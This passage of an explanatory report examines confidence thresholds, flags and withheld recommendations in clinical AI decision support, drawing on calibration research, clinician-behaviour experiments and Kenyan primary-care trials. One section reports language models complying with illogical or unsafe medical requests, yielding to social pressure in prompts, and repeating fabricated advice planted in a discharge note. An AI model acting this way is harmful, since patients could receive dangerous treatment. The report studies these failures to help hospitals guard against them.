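Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients and silence repeated alerts. Their results show that local validation can reveal a badly chosen threshold, but not that it improves patients' outcomes. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations using the model's second version for real-time prediction and more than 100 still using the first.

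### A confident "no" for a rare condition

Within one hospital, a threshold can work for common conditions and fail for rare ones. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that use health records, chest X-rays or both to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. The researchers withheld the most uncertain predictions and measured how well the remaining ones ranked patients.

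Withholding low-confidence predictions made the ranking worse for all five basic models. The best of them, MedFuse, which combines records and X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.739 with every prediction included, but averaged 0.705 across different levels of coverage. Its overall calibration error was only about 2%, which would suggest reliable scores. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the decline to miscalibration that varies by condition and is particularly bad for rare ones. The models often assigned high confidence to wrong predictions and low confidence to correct ones.

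A rare condition can produce confident errors even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, as these invented figures show:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients who have the condition | Software's answer | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 18 | No | 0.98 |
| 32% | 100 | 32 | No | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the software flags the 100 less certain answers, and a doctor may find the 32 ill patients among them. The other 18 ill patients, more than a third of everyone with the condition, are among the 900 who receive a confident "no". The score of 0.98 is accurate, because 98% of those 900 patients are healthy, but the hospital can learn little from it about how many ill patients the software will miss.

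The same example shows why a falling AUROC can mislead. The AUROC is 0.78 across all 1,000 patients but 0.50 among the 900 unflagged patients, because they all have the same predicted risk. Yet the error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%, so the flags have helped. The drop that Lechuga López and colleagues measured doesn't prove that withholding let more errors through.

Their evidence of miscalibration has a similar weakness, because they estimate calibration separately for patients who have a condition and patients who don't. By that measure, any model that is ever unsure would look at least slightly miscalibrated. The software in the example would look badly miscalibrated for the 50 ill patients, since every "no" it gave them was wrong.

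One attempted fix, giving more weight to rare positive cases during training, raised MedFuse's average AUROC after withholding low-confidence predictions from 0.705 to 0.764, while temperature scaling left it unchanged. But the extra weight also raised the overall calibration error from about 2% to 5%. A hospital that chose between the two versions by overall calibration would therefore have picked the one whose remaining predictions ranked patients less accurately.

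A more direct check is to count, for each condition, how many ill patients received an unflagged "no". This requires following up patients whose predictions were not flagged.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty, but not if every answer contains the same mistake. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often this happens with a system that answers each multiple-choice medical question eight times. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical texts and tries again, for up to eight rounds.

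The first eight answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, agreed on 746 questions (59%) from the MedQA exam dataset. Of those unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. An agreement score gives all 746 answers a 1.0, so no threshold on that score can separate the wrong answers from the correct ones. On MedXpertQA, a much harder test, the answers were unanimous for 29% of questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

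Wang and colleagues built ProbeGuard, a system that looks for these errors in two ways. It first compares the explanations behind the eight answers. If the answer is based on real knowledge, the explanations should support one another, whereas a shared mistake may be justified in eight different ways. ProbeGuard then searches for evidence against the answer, adds it to the prompt and has the model answer eight more times.

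Across three sets of questions, this counter-evidence changed the majority answer on 14.0% to 26.5% of the questions with a wrong unanimous answer, but on only 3.3% to 5.5% of those with a correct one. The retrieved texts seem to cause the change, because instructing the model to challenge the answer without giving it new texts changed none of the 746 MedQA answers. Still, the model kept 73.5% to 86.0% of its wrong unanimous answers.

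ProbeGuard combines the two checks into one score and uses Learn-then-Test to choose a threshold with a guaranteed maximum error rate. With that maximum set at 15%, it answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions on average, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. At these rates, it would answer about 413 of the 746 questions, 37 of them wrongly. It would refer the other 333, including 63 of the 100 errors, to a clinician, who would review about four correct answers for every error caught.

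The 15% limit is loose, since answering every unanimous question would have given an error rate of only 13.4%. ProbeGuard withheld so many answers partly because there were too few reviewed questions to prove a lower threshold safe. When the researchers added more questions of the same kind to the calibration data, it could answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions under the same limit. Under a limit of 10%, it could answer 21.9%, and 6.5% of those answers were wrong.

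The search for counter-evidence is also slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question on MedQA, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers. This might be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but probably not for every prescription. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a large model that writes free text.

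Using several different models might reduce shared mistakes, but they can still fail on the same hard questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues saw this in the medical image models they tested. In the apixaban case, different models would all read the same wrong weight, and ProbeGuard's search wouldn't help because the medical literature supports 5 mg for the patient described in the record.

### Unsafe instructions

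A model sometimes follows an unsafe request even when it has the relevant knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a test of five GPT and Llama models that could reliably match drug brand names with generic names. When the researchers then made 50 illogical requests, the models overwhelmingly complied. In one request, the researchers wrote that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug.

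A doctor might mistakenly ask for a potassium supplement for a patient whose potassium is already high. The model might write the recommendation even if it could correctly describe the danger when asked. Its confidence could be high because the response fits the request.

A Mount Sinai-led study in *Communications Medicine* (September 2026) tested whether reminders make models less likely to follow unsafe instructions. Market Business News reports that the researchers gave 20 open-weight models 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 templates and 100 came from a database of real patients. The models chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some prompts included a brief reminder to verify a request or escalate it if it conflicted with safety.

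The reminders added only a few words and reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, with improvement in 19 of the 20 models. About one choice in ten was still potentially harmful. The wording of the request also matters. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites work by Omar and colleagues, also with 20 models, in which social pressure in the prompt raised the rate of harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%.

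The researchers also ran the same prompts repeatedly. In 80.4% of the groups of ten runs, all ten responses fell into the same category. These groups were not necessarily safe, because ten harmful choices would also count as consistent. They would get an agreement score of 1.0, and a threshold would let the advice through without a warning.

The published percentages don't show how often all ten runs in a group were harmful. The other 19.6% of groups contained more than one category of response. At most nine of the ten runs in such a group could be harmful, so these groups could account for harmful choices in up to 17.6% of all runs, which is enough to explain every harmful choice in the study. But nearly all the harmful choices could instead have come from groups in which the ten runs agreed, and then repeated sampling would have detected almost none of them. The researchers would need to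 report how many of the consistent groups were harmful to show how useful an agreement score would be.

The 19.6% also matters to a hospital that tests software before buying it. Some of these groups switched between safe and potentially harmful choices, so one safe response doesn't show that the next will be safe. The study used prepared multiple-choice cases, and its authors say it does not estimate the risk in hospitals.

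Text planted in a record can also steer a model's advice. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* warns that models can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care.

A fixed rule that runs in separate software can be stricter than a reminder in the prompt. For example, the order screen could block potassium supplements when the patient's latest potassium level is above a set limit. The rule would use only the laboratory value and the order, so persuasive wording in the doctor's request or an old note could not affect it.

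### Equal confidence, unequal harm

A confidence score estimates how likely a recommendation is to be right, but not how much harm it would do if it were wrong. For example, patients with rheumatoid arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week, and some have died after taking it daily by mistake.

Suppose the software recommends 15 mg of methotrexate a week for an arthritis patient who should take 12.5 mg a week. For another arthritis patient, who should take 15 mg a week, it recommends 15 mg a day. Both recommendations have a confidence score of 0.95, but the second is seven times the correct dose. A stricter threshold for methotrexate would treat both errors the same way. A rule that blocks daily methotrexate for arthritis would stop the dangerous one, whatever its score.

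Severe errors are common enough to justify such rules. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that, in the test of 31 models on 100 real consultations, models produced severely harmful recommendations in up to 22.2% of cases. The best models made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40.

Most of those errors were omissions, such as a missing test, and a dose limit can't catch them because there is no dose to check. A hospital can write rules for some omissions, such as requiring a recent potassium result before a doctor can sign an order for digoxin. It would be much harder to write a rule for every test that a patient with an unexplained fever might need.

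The evidence for fixed rules comes mainly from ordinary prescribing. In the hospital prescription review system described earlier, mandatory alerts stopped nearly all the problem prescriptions that triggered them. This may not apply to dose limits, because most wrong doses in that system triggered only warnings. The study also counted prescriptions rather than injuries. Since clinicians override most drug-interaction alerts, a hospital should probably reserve mandatory blocks for a short list of errors that are nearly always dangerous.

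Some evidence also supports using a second reviewer. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study across 16 specialties in which pharmacists working with a language model were 1.5 times as good at detecting serious harm as pharmacists working alone. A pharmacist can judge how dangerous an unusual order is even if nobody has written a rule for it.

Rules and pharmacists often depend on the same record as the model. In the apixaban case, 5 mg twice daily is a normal dose, so no maximum-dose rule would block it. If the doctor also prescribed ketoconazole, an interaction rule would still trigger a warning, because it depends only on the drug list. To catch the wrong starting dose, the hospital would need a check that prompts someone to weigh the patient.

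## How clinicians respond to flags and withheld recommendations

A confidence threshold changes what the clinician sees. Whether this protects the patient depends on how the clinician reacts to a flag or a withheld recommendation, and most studies of withholding assume that reaction instead of measuring it.

### The assumption that silence has no effect

Researchers usually estimate the value of withholding recommendations by simulation. They take past cases that have both an AI prediction and a decision a clinician made without AI. They then calculate how often the pair would have been right, using the AI's prediction for some cases and the clinician's decision for the withheld ones.

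The rule for withholding a recommendation compares the software's error rate with the doctor's when working without advice. It therefore assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" decides exactly as they would without the software. If the message itself makes doctors less accurate, the rule withholds recommendations too often.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, using 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. An AI model scored each condition in each case from 0 to 100, for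 135 predictions in all.

Every clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each prediction the researchers withheld, but still saw the predictions for the patient's other conditions. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood the message, which meant that the model might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should make their own assessment.

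The researchers withheld 28 predictions, only about 10% of which were correct. The table compares clinicians' decisions about those 28 under the three conditions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown (mostly wrong) | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

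Withholding the bad predictions returned unneeded treatments to their rate without AI but did not reduce missed treatments. A simulation would have predicted that clinicians would miss 31% of needed treatments when the model deferred, but they missed 42%, about as many as when they saw the wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so withholding may have reduced only the less dangerous error.

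The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the 42% runs from 31% to 53%, and although the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The figures also leave out the other 107 predictions, which were right 91% of the time on average and were always shown. Those predictions may have helped clinicians enough to offset the harm.

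### Why clinicians might read a gap as "no"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the check on their understanding. They may also have been subject to availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely when it comes to mind easily. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia may think mainly about heart failure.

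The two explanations call for different remedies. If clinicians misread the message, clearer wording or more training might be enough. If the visible predictions drew attention away from the missing one, the software could hide all three whenever it withholds one. Jabbour and colleagues describe an earlier wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues in which participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI. The tasks differ too much for that result to show which explanation is right, but a trial could compare hiding one prediction with hiding all three for the same patients.

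The software could also help without giving an answer. Strong and colleagues built a system that does this for spinal MRI reports. When the model's confidence is low, the system passes the report to a person with the best reason to think the disorder is present and the best reason to think it is not. They tested it on the 30 reports for which the model's confidence was lowest, with 20 researchers who had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialize in spinal disorders. Participants answered first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's.

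Having participants answer first should reduce the model's influence on them, and Strong and colleagues regard the pilot as a success. But participants got no guidance when they and the model made the same mistake. The guidance also revealed the model's answer, because the questions were yes-or-no and guidance appeared only after a disagreement. Practicing clinicians might respond differently.

For a drug dose, a more specific message might work better than silence or arguments. A doctor who reads "No dose recommended: the last weight is two years old" knows to weigh the patient again. Jabbour and colleagues tested only a general message, so their results don't show how clinicians would respond to a specific one.

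### Does experience with AI help?

The increase in missed treatments came almost entirely from clinicians who said they had not used a clinical decision support tool before. These 181 clinicians missed 30% of needed treatments without AI and 43% when the model deferred. The 78 who had used such tools missed 35% without AI and 37% when the model deferred.

The comparison is weak evidence that a few months of practice solves the problem. The researchers planned it as an exploratory analysis and did not test it for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and had more men and more physicians, as opposed to nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The question used to divide the groups was vague, too. Most US hospital clinicians have seen drug-interaction warnings, which would count, yet 70% of the participants answered "no". They presumably had something more advanced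 in mind, and participants may have differed on what counted.

A larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), found no such pattern among 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Some got better with AI and others got worse, but years of practice, specialization in chest imaging, and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which. Whether the AI was right mattered more. When they used AI, these radiologists always saw its prediction, so the study doesn't rule out that experience helps people interpret a withheld one.

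Yu and colleagues also showed how a hospital that wants to give AI support only to its weaker clinicians could overestimate how much it helps them. When the researchers measured radiologists' skill and improvement on the same cases, the weakest seemed to benefit most. Much of this was chance, because someone who has an unlucky run on a set of cases will usually do better on them the next time, with or without AI. When the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the link between the two was no longer statistically significant.

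### What the experiment leaves open

Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference between those cases and the later ones. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two AI groups, which the researchers assigned at random. The study was also an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and no real patient depended on the result.

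For a hospital, the study's most important limitation is that it did not use a confidence score. Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They deliberately made this selection imperfect, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real threshold would be far less accurate. In the invented table of 1,000 recommendations, 65% of those below a threshold of 0.90 are correct. Clinicians using such a system would therefore lose much more good advice than the participants did, and would still see some errors with confidence scores above the threshold.

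### What people do with a displayed number

The software could show its confidence score instead of a flag and let the clinician judge. This helps only if clinicians rely less on the advice when the score is lower. The closest evidence concerns a model's overall accuracy and comes from people with no medical training.

In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) summarizes several experiments in which online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. A machine-learning model made its own prediction, and the researchers varied how accurate they said it was. In one experiment by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with the model about 75% of the time when it was described as 60% accurate, and only slightly more often, about 82% of the time, when it was described as 95% accurate.

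Participants' own experience of a model also had little effect on how often they agreed with it. In an experiment by Lu and Yin, they agreed with the model in 64% of cases when it was right half the time, and in 66% when it was right 80% of the time.

Tajima used these results to model how often nurses would make mistakes because of AI advice:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Because reliance barely changes, the error rate depends almost entirely on how often the AI is wrong. For an inexperienced nurse with a complex task, the model predicts that the AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep the error rate below 10%. Tajima presents this figure as an illustration, since he based the model on speed-dating predictions and chose the effects of experience and complexity from theory.

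The experiments may also underestimate how useful a confidence score could be. Stated accuracy is the same for every case, so clinicians can't use it to decide which answers to check, as they could with a score that is 0.95 for one patient and 0.60 for the next. But a clinician who treats 0.60 almost like 0.95 would gain little from the score, and a flag with a specific check to perform may be harder to overlook than a number.

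If the scores are too high, clinicians could in principle learn to discount them. Jabbour and colleagues cite Li and Steyvers (2026) as evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI. But clinicians in a hospital gain that experience slowly. In the table of 1,000, recommendations with a score of 0.95 are right only 90% of the time. A doctor who followed up 20 of them would see two errors on average, instead of the one expected if the score were accurate. But there is a 39% chance that the doctor would see at most one error, and so have no reason to doubt the score.

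Doctors rarely get clear feedback on their decisions. A patient on too high a dose of apixaban may never bleed, and one who does may go to another hospital. It is more reliable for the hospital to correct the AI's confidence scores itself than to hope each doctor will.

### Flags that clinicians learn to ignore

Clinicians have to divide their attention between confidence flags and every other warning on the screen. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues pooled, clinicians overrode about four in five drug-interaction alerts. A confidence flag concerns the software's own advice rather than the doctor's order, but clinicians could easily dismiss it too. A doctor who checks ten flagged doses and finds six or seven of them correct, as the invented table implies, may check the eleventh less carefully.

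Override rates alone can't show whether clinicians ignore important flags, so someone has to review the flagged cases independently. Researchers have done this in Kenya with a system that flags clinicians' work in three colors.

### Three colors of flag in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who complete three years of academic training and a one-year internship. An earlier rule-based system, together with other efforts to improve quality, had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the system covered only some common conditions.

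Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the clinician writes. It runs in the background each time the clinician moves on from an important field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green check mark means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision, so the tool works at level A1, where software only advises.

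The colors indicate the model's level of concern about the clinician's plan, not the probability that its own advice is right, so they are not a confidence threshold. The model chooses each color directly, using descriptions and examples in its prompt, so Penda has no numerical cutoff to adjust. The tool's use in real care still shows how clinicians respond to graded flags.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to use AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

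In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. The published figures imply that the raters still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

Those rates partly reflect strict or inconsistent grading, because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters also saw only the written record, so a clinician who learned to write notes that satisfied the software would look better even if the patient's care had not changed. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

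### Getting clinicians to act on a red flag

At first, clinicians mostly did not act on the red pop-up alerts. The share of visits that ended with at least one red concern unresolved, which Penda called the "left in red" rate, started at 35% to 40% both for clinicians with AI Consult and for those without it. Penda could measure the rate in the second group because the tool ran there in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without showing them.

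Penda changed several things before and during the study:

- In early tests, red alerts appeared too often because the patient's history was incomplete, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.
- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of unfinished notes, which led to a series of inappropriate pop-ups. Engineers stopped this.
- Clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming, so Penda added the green check mark.
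- Responses became slow when many clinicians used the tool at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.
- Colleagues coached clinicians who ignored alerts, and managers showed each clinician how their "left in red" rate compared with their peers'.

The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so the improvement probably came from the faster responses, better alerts and coaching. But toward the end, the clinicians who left the most visits in red were getting worse.

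The colors were informative for diagnosis and treatment, as the share of visits with an error shows:

| Final color | Diagnostic error | Treatment error | Error in ordering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended with a green mark for treatment, so green did not mean safe. For tests, the color was unrelated to the chance of an error. A clinician who stopped thinking after seeing green would miss many problems. Korom and colleagues found no type of error that was more common with the tool, which is reassuring. But these clinicians had already written their own plan when the green mark appeared. A doctor who receives a recommendation without a flag may have no plan of their own.

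Coaching does not ensure that clinicians act on every alert. In *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, Sofi reports that two patients died during the study whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, the clinician ignored several red alerts. Sofi also reports that visits with the tool took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

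### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have it. The difference could have been due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. A later trial was designed to measure patients' outcomes more carefully.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

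Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

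The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a drop from 2% to 1%. One of its authors told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. So far, the evidence of benefit concerns the quality of documented care. An independent panel of six Kenyan physicians judged that clinicians with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

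The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which gives the clearest picture of how clinicians respond to a serious flag.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | | Followed it partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | Did not follow it | 232 |

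In 716 cases, the panel judged that the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice was unjustified. At least 634 of those cases must have involved safe and appropriate advice, because only 82 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. The more common problem here was that clinicians made too little use of good advice, whereas in the experiments on automation bias they followed wrong advice too readily.

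Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to follow the alerts. A hospital that added a target, such as one for the "left in red" rate, would reward clinicians for agreeing with the software even when it is wrong. If clinicians had followed all 1,000 alerts, they would have followed the 42 unsafe or inappropriate ones. The hospital would need to review a sample of followed alerts as well as ignored ones.

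*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier study of the same tool, found that clinicians' changes fully removed the risk in their original notes in only 12% of the cases they amended, so a clinician who acts on a flag may still fix only part of the problem.

Flags seem most useful when they prompt the clinician to examine the patient. WEMU describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The murmur was not in the record, so neither she nor the model could have found it by rereading the notes. A prompt to weigh the patient who needs apixaban would work the same way.

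### How many errors get past both safeguards

The invented table of 1,000 recommendations can show how much the clinician's reaction matters. At a threshold of 0.90, 140 of the table's 200 errors are among the 400 flagged recommendations, and 60 are among the 600 that are not flagged. The catch rates below are also invented, and in this example clinicians never change a correct recommendation to a wrong one.

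| What clinicians do | Flagged errors that remain | Unflagged errors that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| See no flags and catch half of all errors | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Catch 70% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged ones | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Catch 70% of flagged errors and stop checking the rest | 42 | 60 | 102 |
| Tire of flags and catch 50% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged ones | 70 | 42 | 112 |

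At the catch rates in the second row, flags prevent 16 errors, a modest gain for 400 warnings. If clinicians stop checking unflagged advice, the gain disappears. If they also treat flags as routine, as many do with drug alerts, the hospital is worse off than without a threshold.

Even when the total falls, the risk rises for some patients. Suppose the wrong apixaban dose has a confidence score of 0.95. In a system without flags, the doctor has a 50% chance of catching the error. In the second row, that chance falls to 30%, because the doctor is less careful when a recommendation isn't flagged.

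Whether unflagged recommendations are worth checking depends on how harmful an error is. In the second row, clinicians check 600 unflagged recommendations to catch 18 errors. If catching one error justifies 50 reviews, catching 18 justifies 900, so the 600 checks are worthwhile. They are not worthwhile if catching an error justifies only 10 reviews, because 18 errors would then justify only 180.

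If the software withholds its 400 flagged recommendations, doctors decide those cases themselves. If they were wrong in 10% of them, they would make 40 errors. Adding the 42 unflagged errors that remain when doctors catch 30% would bring the total to 82, slightly better than with flags. But if the message that the software has no recommendation raised the doctors' error rate to 15%, they would make 60 errors, for a total of 102. Jabbour and colleagues' results make such an increase plausible, though its size would depend on the task.

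If the software could place all 1,000 orders without review, 200 errors would reach patients. With read-only access, clinicians catch 100 of those errors in the first row, 116 in the second, 98 in the third and 88 in the fourth.

In the third row, read-only access makes no difference to the 600 unflagged orders. Software that placed those orders itself and sent only the flagged ones to a clinician would also leave 102 errors. Having a person enter the orders would still help if something went badly wrong, such as an update that doubled every dose, because that person would probably notice after a few orders. Read-only access also adds little when the software withholds a recommendation, because the software then has no recommendation to turn into an order.

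A hospital could measure whether flags make its clinicians careless by showing all of them the recommendations but showing the flags to only a random half. It would record the hidden flags in shadow mode, as Penda did, and pharmacists would review orders based on unflagged recommendations in both groups. With the invented numbers, 5% of those orders would be wrong among clinicians who see no flags. If clinicians who see flags stopped checking unflagged advice, their rate would be 10%, and about 430 orders per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If they only became less careful, their rate would be 7%, and the pharmacists would have to review about 2,200 orders per group, or more if a few clinicians wrote most of them.
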